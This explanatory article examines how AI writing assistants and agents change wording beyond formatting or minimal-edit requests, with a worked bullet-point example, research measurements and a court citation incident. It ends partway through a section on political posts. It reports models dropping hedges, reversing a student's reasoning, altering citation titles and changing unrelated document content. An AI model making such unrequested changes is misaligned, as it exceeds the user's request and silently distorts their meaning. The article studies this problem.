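# When AI writing assistants rewrite text they were asked only to format, and how edits can be kept within scope

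## What counts as formatting, and what counts as rewriting?

AI writing assistants, most of them chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft and edit text on request. Formatting is one of the simplest jobs people give them, and includes breaking a long block into paragraphs, turning sentences into bullet points, adding headings and putting references into a citation style. People who ask for this usually want the wording to stay the same. Sometimes the assistant also drops a phrase, substitutes a synonym or swaps two sentences. Readers can easily miss these changes because the new layout makes the whole page look different.

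A formatting-only request asks for a change to a text's layout or markup without changing any words. Markup is the symbols or codes that set layout and style, such as the asterisks in Markdown (a plain-text notation common in chatbot output) or the tags in HTML, the language of web pages. The scope of a request is the set of changes it permits, and an unrequested change is any change outside that set. Over-editing is a narrower fault, in which the assistant does the task but changes more than the task required, such as rewriting a sentence to make it smoother when asked to fix one comma. A minimal edit is the smallest change that fulfils the request.

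### How often people ask for edits

The best public figures come from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Writing accounted for 24% of messages in mid-2025, down from 36% a year earlier, and for about 40% of work-related messages. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied.

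That fraction is probably too high. It includes a category for generating arguments and summaries, which the researchers' instructions to the classifier reserve for topics the user has not provided in detail, such as an essay about Abraham Lincoln. Without that category, editing and translation still make up a little over half of the writing messages. Editing or critiquing a supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages, or roughly 280 million requests a day at the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion daily messages.

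Nobody knows how many of those concern formatting alone, because none of the classifier's 24 categories isolates it. A request for bullet points would presumably be classed as editing, along with requests to shorten a paragraph or proofread an article. Newer data do not isolate formatting either, but they show that demand for writing help has lasted. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the three leading uses of ChatGPT, and in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers messages up to September 2026, writing comes up more often at work than outside it.

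People also ask for changes to text that the assistant wrote. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) had a language model search 97,965 mostly English conversations with ChatGPT models three times for edit requests. All three passes found an edit request in 18,992 conversations, about 19%. Kikuta included only conversations in which the user wrote again after a reply, and users most often asked for edits to code, so the share for prose in ordinary chats could be quite different.

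### The levels of editing

Professional editors settled questions of scope long before chatbots existed by agreeing on a level of edit before the work began. Robert Van Buren and Mary Fran Buehler devised one influential scheme at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in a report that the wiki *Technical Editing* dates to 1980. *The levels of edit, second edition* distinguishes nine types of edit, with format coming before mechanical style (house rules on matters such as capitals and numerals), language and substantive editing. It groups these types into five cumulative levels. A client who ordered the middle level got every type up to and including format and none beyond it, and so could have a text laid out without having it reworded.

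Current professional guidance divides editing work slightly differently. The *Code of Practice* of the UK's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) puts layout and markup, the lightest work, in its first level of copyediting. This level is for clients who will accept most of the text as it stands and want it marked up for the typesetter. The editor also tidies inconsistencies and clumsy phrasing, so the level allows more than a formatting-only request does.

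Proofreading is a final check against an approved master copy. According to the Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading*, proofreaders do not change content. They query problems, and whoever is responsible decides what to do. CIEP lets proofreaders correct typographical errors but warns them against trying to "improve" the copyeditor's work unless the client asks.

A copyeditor may also correct the language in line with a style sheet, make citations consistent, and repair sentences that are unclear or ungrammatical. Under the Australian guidance, a copyeditor may not restructure the content, shorten it or write new material, and may not format it either, because formatting is a separate job. Substantive editing, the deepest level, allows the editor to reorganise and reword. CIEP's version also allows outright rewriting if the publisher has agreed with the author that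 the text needs it. An editor who thinks a sentence could be better still needs permission from the client's brief to change it.

Researchers who build grammar-correction software similarly distinguish minimal edits, which enforce basic grammar and keep the author's meaning and sentence structure, from fluency edits, which also smooth the phrasing. Paraphrase goes further than either. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) shows all three applied to one learner's sentence. The learner wrote "searches the way how to learn english", which a human expert minimally corrected to "searches for the way to learn English". When asked to correct the grammar with no limit on its edits, gpt-4o-mini produced "searches for ways to learn English". When asked to paraphrase, it produced "seeks ways to improve their skills", which no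 longer mentions English and could refer to any skill.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has written two sentences:

> The trial ran for six weeks. We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.

The researcher asks an assistant to put this in bullet points and gets back:

> - Trial duration: 6 weeks
> - 14 of 20 patients showed improvement
> - Two patients withdrew early

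The list is neat and a busy reader might prefer it. The request covered the bullets, the line breaks and, on a reasonable reading, the capitals and full stops that go with them. It did not cover the following:

- "The trial ran for" became the label "Trial duration", and "six" became "6".
- "We think" disappeared.
- "The 20 patients" became "20 patients", so the phrase no longer marks the 20 as the whole group.
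- "Improved" became "showed improvement", which sounds more like a measurement.
- "But" disappeared, and with it the signal that the dropouts count against the good news.
- "Two dropped out" became "Two patients withdrew".

Most of these changes are matters of taste, but dropping "We think" changes the meaning. It turns a judgement by the people who ran the trial into a result, and a careful reader would want to know how they reached that judgement. Somebody who copies the second bullet into a slide will present a 70% improvement rate as a finding, when the researcher only claimed to believe it, and nothing in the list would prompt anyone to check.

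A version within scope needs two bullets:

> - The trial ran for six weeks.
> - We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.

All 19 words are there, in order.

A model removed a hedge much like the lost "We think" from a real student essay, though it was asked to edit grammar rather than formatting. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays on self-driving cars and, in one condition, told them to fix surface errors and leave the content alone. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks do not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku's revision dropped the "perhaps". It also changed the reason to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite and no longer supports the conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this case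 as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

### Borderline cases

Some formatting requests require new or changed words. If a user asks for headings, the assistant has to write them. It makes sense to read that request as allowing new headings but no changes to the body text. Even so, a heading can add a claim. "Results" above the second bullet is harmless, while "Most patients improved" would repeat the problem with "We think". CIEP lists writing "concise, factual subheadings" among a web editor's tasks, in the same item as shortening sentences and paragraphs, which fits the idea that headings are partly composition. Changing the citation style may also turn a first name into an initial or "and" into "&", which the Australian guidance treats as copyediting. A request for a new style allows those changes only in the references.

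If the researcher had insisted on a list of three bullets, the third would begin "but two dropped out early", which reads badly by itself. Deleting "but" would fix the grammar and remove the contrast. An assistant can keep "but", keep the two clauses in one bullet, or delete "but" and tell the researcher. How much latitude it should take depends on how literally assistants should read requests in general.

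In poems and code, changing the layout can change the meaning even when every word stays the same. William Carlos Williams broke a line in "The Red Wheelbarrow" between "wheel" and "barrow", and joining the two words removes the effect of the break. In Python, indentation determines which instructions belong to a loop. An instruction indented under the loop runs on every pass, but if it is moved to the left margin, it runs once, after the loop has finished. Checking that the words are identical is a good test for ordinary prose, but poems and programs also need their spaces and line breaks protected.

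### How a chatbot returns an edited text

A human editor with a word processor types only where something should change and leaves the rest of the document alone. A chatbot that answers in the chat window normally generates its whole reply, using a language model that reads and writes text in tokens. Each token is a word or part of a word, and Chatterji and colleagues put a typical one at roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on all the text so far, including the request and the user's text. In a step-by-step process called decoding, the software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the output and runs the model again for the next.

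In the second bullet of the patient example, "We" and "14" are both candidates for the text after the bullet symbol. If decoding picks "14", the bullet loses its opening, and ordinary decoding does not go back to restore it.

In whole-document regeneration, a model returns an edited text by writing all of it again. It has no separate step for copying the passages that should stay the same. Those passages stay the same when the model gives each original token a high probability and decoding selects it. This usually works well, but the risk of a change grows with the length of the text. If each token had an independent probability *p* of matching the original, a text of *n* tokens would be unchanged with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 1,000, about 750 words, that is 0.37. Real models do not make errors at a fixed and independent rate, and they will reproduce many texts far more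 reliably than this. The calculation only shows why a small tendency to reword matters more in a long document than in a short one.

### Diffs and edit distance

The alternative to sending back the whole text is to send back only what changed. A diff is a list of the differences between two versions of a text. Programmers use diffs constantly, and the common form marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus:

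```
- We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.
+ 14 of 20 patients showed improvement
+ Two patients withdrew early
```

A diff can show a user what an assistant changed. It can also be used to make the edit, with the model writing the diff and ordinary software applying it, so that the lines the diff leaves out stay the same.

Edit distance reduces the comparison to a number. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, also known as Levenshtein distance, and it can count characters or whole words. To compute it for words, write *d*(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the first *i* words of the original and the first *j* words of the new version. Turning *i* words into none takes *i* deletions, and turning none into *j* words takes *j* insertions, so *d*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *d*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value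 is the smallest of three options:

- *d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes a word;
- *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts one;
- *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 if the two current words differ, which keeps or substitutes one.

For "the 20 patients improved" and "20 patients showed improvement", filling in the values row by row gives:

| | (start) | 20 | patients | showed | improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
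| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| patients | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| improved | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The answer, three edits, is in the bottom right corner. One way to make them is to delete "the", replace "improved" with "showed" and insert "improvement".

For the whole patient example, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the distance from the original to the faulty list is 11. Dividing by the original's 19 words gives a word error rate of 58%. The version within scope has a distance of zero, which software can check automatically. Uluslu and colleagues compared gpt-4o-mini's versions of 450 learner essays with human minimal corrections and found a word error rate of 26.3% when they asked for grammar correction and 54.2% when they asked for a paraphrase. A three-line list is a tiny sample compared with 450 essays, but by this measure the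 "formatted" trial report differs from its source about as much as a paraphrase would.

An obvious weakness of this number is that every edit counts equally. Changing "six" to "6" adds one to the distance, and so does deleting "perhaps" from the essay on self-driving cars.

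## How often do models change the words when asked only for formatting?

Edit distance measures how much a text changed. Researchers can measure how often models make any unrequested change to the wording with the exact-match rate, which is the share of outputs that match the input word for word, ignoring permitted changes.

Few people have measured how often this happens. The most direct figures come from a study of paragraph breaks, in which 9% to 17% of outputs had changes beyond spacing, punctuation and capitals. That study used models from 2024, and there appears to be no comparable test of the strongest current models.

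### Paragraph breaks

In *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) studied speech transcripts, which often have no paragraph breaks. They collected 5,193 TED talks whose published transcripts already had paragraphs. The talks averaged about 113 sentences each. They asked three of Meta's Llama models to insert paragraph breaks into transcripts from this collection.

The prompt defined a paragraph, listed cues for a break, such as a shift in topic, and told the model to keep the original text exactly as given. The model always picked the most probable token, so random sampling caused none of the changes. Retkowski and Waibel compared each output with its transcript, first strictly and then more and more leniently. In the model names below, 8B and 70B mean 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

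| Share of outputs that matched | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring only paragraph breaks | 59% | 64% | 63% |
| Also ignoring other whitespace | 80% | 87% | 89% |
| Also ignoring punctuation and capitals | 83% | 88% | 91% |
| Length within 5% of the original | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Over a third of the outputs failed the strictest comparison, but at least half of those differed only in whitespace, such as a doubled space, which few users would mind. Differences in punctuation or capitals account for another 1% to 3% of outputs. The remaining failures, 9% to 17% of outputs, had at least one letter or digit that differed from the transcript.

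Retkowski and Waibel call these differences hallucinations but do not sort them by type, so it is less clear what they were. Some could be typo corrections, which the prompt ruled out but a speaker might welcome. The only failures they interpret are the 1% of the smallest model's outputs that missed the length target, which they attribute to occasional severe errors such as dropped passages.

A user who compared word counts would usually miss changes to the wording, because nearly every output, including most of those with changed words, was within 5% of the original length. In a talk of 113 sentences, an output could lose five sentences of average length and still be within that range.

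These rates are also per talk, and a talk counts as a failure whether it has one changed word or fifty. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being changed, a 17% failure rate over 113 sentences would mean about one altered sentence in 600, and a 9% rate about one in 1,200. The true share is higher if changes cluster in certain talks.

The paper does not give the number of talks the table is based on. If the table covers the 520 talks set aside for testing, sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, too small to change the conclusion. When Retkowski and Waibel used software that restricted the same models to choosing where the breaks went, every output matched the original text on every comparison.

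### Punctuation and accents

Restoring punctuation is a similar task, because it should add marks without changing the words. *PersianPunc* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 Persian sentences without punctuation. The prompt forbade changes to the words several times, partly in capitals, but GPT-4o still changed words in about 5% of samples. It removed words that seemed unnecessary, replaced informal words with formal ones and corrected apparent spelling or grammar mistakes, but it never added words.

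The difference between one sentence in 20 and one in 600 may be partly due to the sources. The Persian collection includes blogs and Telegram posts, whose informal wording gives a model more to "correct" than a published TED transcript does. The prompt language may also have contributed, since the prompt was in English and the text was in Persian.

In *PersianPunc*, only 50.1% of GPT-4o's sentences matched the reference completely. But Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues also trained a small model that picks a punctuation mark for each word and cannot change the words, and it matched only 61.8%. Most of GPT-4o's mismatches must therefore be disagreements about punctuation, often about where a comma belongs, rather than changed words.

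Work on Tagalog accents gives a lower figure. In *TDR* (2026), a dataset for restoring the accents that distinguish otherwise identical words, language models trained on the task sometimes got the accents right but changed something else in the sentence. The share of sentences with correct accents was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share that were entirely correct. The other changes included spaces and punctuation, so the share of sentences with altered words is probably smaller.

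A model can keep every word and still format the text badly. *Efficient Punctuation Restoration via Weighted Lookahead Scoring Method for Streaming ASR Systems* (2026) includes an example from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, which was asked only to insert punctuation in a 13-word sentence about waste. It returned all 13 words in order, a perfect score by exact word match, but put a comma after each of the first 12.

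### Tags and other markup

Adding tags to a text is closer to what a chatbot does when someone asks for HTML. In *Building an Ensemble LLM Semantic Tagger for UN Security Council Resolutions*, Ghaly (2026) had seven OpenAI models tag places, dates, organisations and similar items in ten resolutions. Ghaly prompted them to return the text "without any addition or omission" and ran each model twice on each document.

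Ghaly's score compares how often each pair of neighbouring characters occurs in the original and in the output. It adds up the differences, subtracts them from the total number of pairs in the original and gives the result as a percentage of that total. GPT-4.1 scored 99.99%, GPT-5.1 scored 99.95% and GPT-4o scored 97.10%.

The first two results are very good. The resolutions averaged about 5,800 characters, so GPT-5.1's score amounts to roughly three mismatched pairs per resolution. Replacing one letter in the middle of a word can cause four mismatches, because it removes two old pairs and adds two new ones. On average, then, GPT-5.1 changed less than the equivalent of one letter per resolution.

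GPT-4o's score is harder to interpret. An average loss of 2.9% over 20 outputs could mean light rewording throughout or a single output that lost more than half its text. Swapping two sentences would also barely change the score, since nearly all their character pairs would remain.

Some of the smaller models did much worse. GPT-4.1-nano scored 68%, and its outputs were shorter on average than its inputs even though it added more than 80 tags per document, so it left text out. GPT-5-nano scored zero, but probably not because of rewording, since every run used up the 8,000-token limit without producing a tag.

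*Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026) covers models trained to reproduce persuasive essays with tags around the arguments. The alteration rate was 0.23% for GPT-2, 0.89% for OPT and 7.2% for Llama 3, although most of Llama 3's errors were malformed tags and similar breakdowns. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is by far the weakest of the three in general, so being good at language does not seem to guarantee careful copying.

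*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that models splitting long texts into meaningful pieces occasionally skipped or paraphrased some of the content, but it gives no rate. Its solution was to have the model return only the positions of the cuts.

No one appears to have published measurements of how often chatbots change words when they convert prose to Markdown or HTML, add headings, or turn sentences into bullet points. The lack of data on bullet points is the most worrying, because making a list can lead to the kind of clipped phrasing that removed "We think" from the patient example. Chatbots probably change words more often when they make bullet points than when they add paragraph breaks, which leave sentences as they were, but nobody has shown this.

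Unrequested changes are also hard to measure when models tidy transcripts, because the request usually permits some changes to the words. Ghaly also had the models clean up scanned resolutions, and the best score was 84.9%. But the prompt asked them to correct scanning errors and use a new column layout, so the score mixes changes Ghaly wanted with any he did not.

### Newer models and Word documents

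The best recent evidence concerns agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task and can edit a file directly instead of writing its text out again. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) took real Word documents, stripped the formatting from one item in each, such as a header, a table or a paragraph, and tested whether six agents could restore it. It used 280 tasks, each with three versions of the instructions, and separately checked whether the rest of the document had stayed the same.

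| Agent | Rest of the document unchanged | Formatting task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% | 60.2% |
| Claude Code with GLM 5.2 | 90.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0% | 43.8% |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 85.1% | 31.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 41.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 55.7% | 32.3% |

These figures cover more than rewording, because an output failed the check if any other item differed at all. Common causes included changed text, formatting that spread to unrelated items, and changes to the document's structure. Ding and colleagues do not count the text changes separately.

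The check could also miss some rewording. It skips the item the agent was supposed to format, and that item is scored only on its formatting. An agent that fixed a paragraph's font and also rewrote its second sentence could pass both the check and the formatting evaluation.

The results suggest that the software around a model matters a great deal. All three models that ran in Claude Code left about 90% of documents otherwise intact, including GLM 5.2, which completed far fewer tasks than Opus 4.6. Both models in Codex did much worse. No model ran in both programs, though, so the table can't separate the program's effect from the model's. Ding and colleagues did find that some agents unpacked the Word file and edited its underlying code directly, which can corrupt the document.

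Rao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What to Format and How*, measured a related problem, which is how often formatting changes fell outside the request. Their figures don't cover changes to wording. For GPT-5, the share of formatting changes outside the request ranged from 0.43% to 9.49%, depending on the tools it used. The lowest figure is less impressive than it looks, because with those tools GPT-5 got only 4.5% of the requested formatting right, and an agent that does very little has few chances to exceed the request.

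For plain text, the closest evidence on a recent model comes from *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), which tested whether models could reproduce passages exactly, without any formatting. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 97% of the time with code, 77% with literature and only 56% with contracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 91%, 80% and 42%. A formatting request adds a second task to the copying, but the two differ too much to estimate an error rate for formatting from these results.

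### Citations

No study appears to count how many words change when a model restyles an existing reference list. The closest is *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2025), revised in 2026 to include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Dahl and Martínez gave six models complete and accurate details of legal sources and asked for citations that followed the *Bluebook*, the standard American manual of legal citation. On average, 42.6% of the citations were fully correct. The figure was 71.5% when the models only had to convert an existing case citation to a short form.

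Missing italics were enough to fail a citation, so most of these failures may not involve changed wording. Dahl and Martínez describe serious errors as rare, but their examples are worrying. One model left out the author of a law review article, and another shortened "rev'd on other grounds" to "rev'd". The missing words mean that the higher court reversed the decision for an unrelated reason. Without them, the case looks as if it no longer supports the point it is cited for.

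Models can get a title wrong even when the prompt contains it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models received a paper's title and first author and had to produce a full entry in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists. Across 2,793 entries, 80.6% of the titles were correct, 13.9% were partly correct (mostly with small formatting differences), and about 5.5% were neither.

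Errors of this sort reached a federal court in May 2025, in a lawsuit over song lyrics that Concord and other music publishers had brought against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyers challenged one of the footnote citations in an expert declaration by an Anthropic data scientist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) reported that Google found no other references to an article with the cited title. The judge gave Anthropic until 15 May to explain.

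Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer for Anthropic at Latham & Watkins, gave the explanation in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). She said that the article was real and that a colleague had found it through Google. She had given Claude a link to it and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

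Claude's mistake was in generating a citation, though it became known as a formatting mistake. According to the declaration, Dukanovic supplied a link, so Claude had to find or guess the title and authors. Dahl and Martínez retell the incident as though she had also supplied the correct title, which would make it a much clearer case of a model rewriting what it was given.

In the same declaration, Dukanovic reports two smaller errors that fit that description better. While the lawyers were using Claude to format other citations, the title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" became "Sample Size Estimation", and the author "Windward Environmental LLC" became "Lower Windward Environmental LLC". Dukanovic says the formatting process introduced both errors, but the declaration does not reproduce the prompts, so the exact request is unknown. The new title reasonably describes the same subject, so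 the error is easy to overlook, but the title would not help anyone searching for the source.

The lawyers' manual check missed all of these errors. The reviewers had clicked the link, read the article and confirmed that it supported the expert's point. They had even corrected the volume and page numbers in the citation with the false title.

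## How much do models change when asked for grammar fixes or minimal edits?

Researchers have tested grammar correction and light editing far more often than formatting. Unlike formatting, both tasks require the assistant to change some words, so even a perfect correction would fail an exact-match test against the original text. Researchers instead compare the model's edits with a person's edits to the same text.

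The results give a good idea of what models change once they start changing words, and of how much the amount of change depends on how the user phrases the request. They can't tell us how often models change words when asked only to format.

### Overcorrection

People who build grammar-correction software call over-editing "overcorrection". *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) defines it as changing already grammatical text to make it more fluent, or adding stray remarks such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence". Typical cases are swapped synonyms, polished style and rephrased clauses. Most of these would be fine as fluency edits and count as faults only when the user wanted a minimal correction.

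Researchers measure overcorrection by comparing a model's edits with the minimal corrections that human annotators made to the same text. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match a human edit, and recall is the share of the human edits that the model also made.

Suppose a text has ten errors. A model that makes 20 edits and fixes eight of the errors has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. A cautious model that makes five edits and fixes four of the errors has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. Overcorrection therefore shows up as high recall with low precision. This pattern is so dependable that *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, a 2025 paper, uses it deliberately. The first pass overcorrects to catch as many errors as possible, and the second removes the unnecessary edits.

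Benchmarks usually combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in a score called F0.5:

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

The heavy editor scores 0.44 and the cautious one 0.67, although their figures mirror each other. Staruch, Gralinski and Dzienisiewicz (2025) write in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* that benchmarks favour precision because a wrong suggestion is considered worse than a missed error, and someone who wants a document formatted would presumably agree.

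Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on 4,384 sentences from learner and student essays. Their plain prompt asked for a version with all grammatical and spelling errors fixed. Their minimal-edit prompt asked for the smallest possible edit to each error and ruled out paraphrase, changes of style and extra fluency. These are the results for three of the models when they received one sentence at a time:

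| Model | Plain prompt: precision | Plain prompt: recall | Minimal-edit prompt: precision | Minimal-edit prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 70.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 53.8% | 65.6% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 46.9% | 56.4% | 27.6% |

With the plain prompt, over 40% of Opus 4.6's edits, and over half of the other two models', matched none of the annotators' edits. The minimal-edit prompt raised precision for all three, but recall fell by about 20 points. Opus 4.6 made fewer unnecessary changes but also left many real errors uncorrected, so its F0.5 score barely changed.

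Precision somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it also penalizes good corrections that differ from the annotator's. In the learner's sentence about searching for "the way to learn English", gpt-4o-mini changed "the way" to "ways". The result was good English, but the change would count as an error because the human expert had kept "the way".

The human corrections can be wrong too. Karpo and Chernodub used eight corrected sentences from the training data as examples for models, and one ends "than say saying something stupid". A model that wrote something better would lose points for differing from the human correction.

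The number of edits also depended on how many sentences a model received at once. With a longer prompt that included examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 at a time. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%. Part of the increase came from missed errors, since recall fell as the batches grew. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that models have less attention left for polishing when they process many sentences, but they did not test this.

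Some unnecessary edits seem to be random. Goto and colleagues reduce overcorrection by collecting several corrections of the same sentence and keeping only the edits that appear in enough of them. This method would not remove unnecessary edits that a model made every time.

Careful prompting can improve precision a great deal. On a separate test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision rose from about 53% with the plain prompt to 82% with batches of 15 sentences and a long prompt tuned for this task, equal to that of the best single model trained specially for minimal edits. But Karpo and Chernodub tried roughly a hundred versions of the prompt for each model they tuned, and someone who pastes in an essay and asks for a grammar check will get something closer to the plain result.

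### Traces of the writer

Precision treats all unnecessary edits alike. Uluslu and colleagues looked more specifically at how much of a writer's own way of using English survives each level of editing.

The 450 essays came from speakers of nine languages, 50 for each. The researchers masked names, places and nationalities, then asked two models to identify each writer's native language from the English alone. The table shows how often the models were right.

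| Version of the essay | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Minimal correction by a human expert | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Minimal correction by a specialised model | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Grammar correction by gpt-4o-mini | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| Paraphrase by gpt-4o-mini | 28.7% | 25.3% |

GPT-4o's score fell by about four points when the errors were fixed and by 24 when gpt-4o-mini was asked to correct the grammar, so most of the larger drop came from changes beyond the minimal corrections. A learner who only wanted the mistakes fixed got much more editing than that, though many learners would be glad to lose these traces, and some people would read the prompt's opening, "Improve my English grammar", as an invitation to polish.

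The word counts lead to the same conclusion. The original essays had a word error rate of 13.0% against the expert's minimal corrections, about half that of gpt-4o-mini's versions, so gpt-4o-mini's edits moved the essays further from those corrections. An automatic comparison of meaning still scored gpt-4o-mini's versions 0.92 out of 1, so a check on meaning alone would have missed most of the extra changes.

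Such a score can also miss changes in meaning. One Hindi speaker wrote that English as a secondary language "is known as across word where it is not as first the language". The writer probably meant that people know English across the world, including where it is not the first language. In gpt-4o-mini's correction, English "is referred to as a foreign language" wherever it is not people's first. This is grammatical, but it now describes what English is called rather than where people know it. The specialised model fixed a few small errors and left the sentence garbled, so a reader could at least see that the meaning was unclear and ask the writer.

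### Student essays and their authors' own revisions

Abdulhai and colleagues could compare models with the people who wrote the texts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used five kinds of instruction:

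- revise the essay generally;
- make minimal edits;
- revise for grammar;
- finish the essay from its first paragraph;
- expand on its ideas.

The students typically changed the frequency of adjectives, pronouns and other word classes by less than 5%. When asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The resulting essays sounded more formal and less like one person giving an opinion.

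The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with a divergence score, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word use differs more. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 when asked for minimal edits.

The main text of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes the condition behind those figures as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt printed in the appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model that rewrote the whole essay at the same length would have followed that prompt, so the figures don't show how much models change when asked for minimal edits.

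The vocabulary scores fit that reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.48 when the prompt asked for a general revision, lower than in the supposedly minimal condition. The 40% to 87% rise in adjectives is therefore evidence about rewriting and doesn't prove that models ignore requests for minimal edits.

The grammar condition is a fairer test, though its prompt was also looser than the main text suggests. The models were told to revise the essay for grammar, but not to leave the content alone. In the main analysis, they also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that received "revise for grammar" along with a request for better evidence had conflicting instructions.

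In the appendix, Abdulhai and colleagues report how far each essay moved when the models revised it for grammar without the comments. They measured this with an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average shift was 0.010 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the comments, it was about three times as large for Gemini (0.033) and GPT-5 mini (0.042), so most of the movement in the grammar condition seems to have come from the comments.

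Removing the comments had much less effect on the "minimal" condition. Measured with a second embedding, whose numbers are not comparable with those of the first, Gemini's shift rose from 0.312 to 0.347 and GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.294 to 0.240. On the same embedding, a grammar request without comments shifted the essays by only 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. Without comments, the "minimal" request, which used the word "rewrite", therefore shifted the essays about nine times as much as "revise for grammar" for Gemini and nearly five times as much for GPT-5 mini.

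On average, these models stayed fairly close to the original when given a short, plain request for grammar fixes, which is more reassuring than the paper's headline findings. But average embedding shift is a poor way to detect a single altered claim, because reversing a comparison or dropping a "perhaps" changes only a few words in a whole essay.

An average can hide changes in meaning like those in the essay where Claude dropped a "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason. In the same grammar edit, Claude also added two conditions. The tension of the transition would last "until production costs are reduced", and America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The student had doubted whether the cars were worth having yet, but the edits imply that they will be once they are cheap and efficient enough.

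The main analysis included the expert's comments, so these additions may be responses to one of them, but they still wouldn't be grammar fixes.

All three models were also small and from 2025 or earlier. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test the larger models that the same companies sold at the time, so the results are weak evidence about how the best current models handle a grammar request.

### Did the writers mind?

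In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use gpt-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 took little or no text from it, including 12 who refused to let it write any of their essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without AI did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. The share of essays that stayed neutral on the question was about 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI.

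People chose how heavily to use the model, so those with weaker opinions or less interest in the task may have been more inclined to let it write. The trial also asked people to write an essay from scratch, which is very different from asking for a grammar check. Still, if people can notice that a text no longer sounds like them and be content with it anyway, their satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant stayed within scope.

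### Political posts

People who ask a model to polish their text allow it to do more than fix grammar, but few would expect it to change which side they take. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) tested this by asking nine models to improve human-written Twitter posts on six contested topics. LinkedIn offered a similar writing feature for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

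The models had standing instructions to make posts clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning. They were then asked to do one of three things: improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model produced five versions for each of the three requests.

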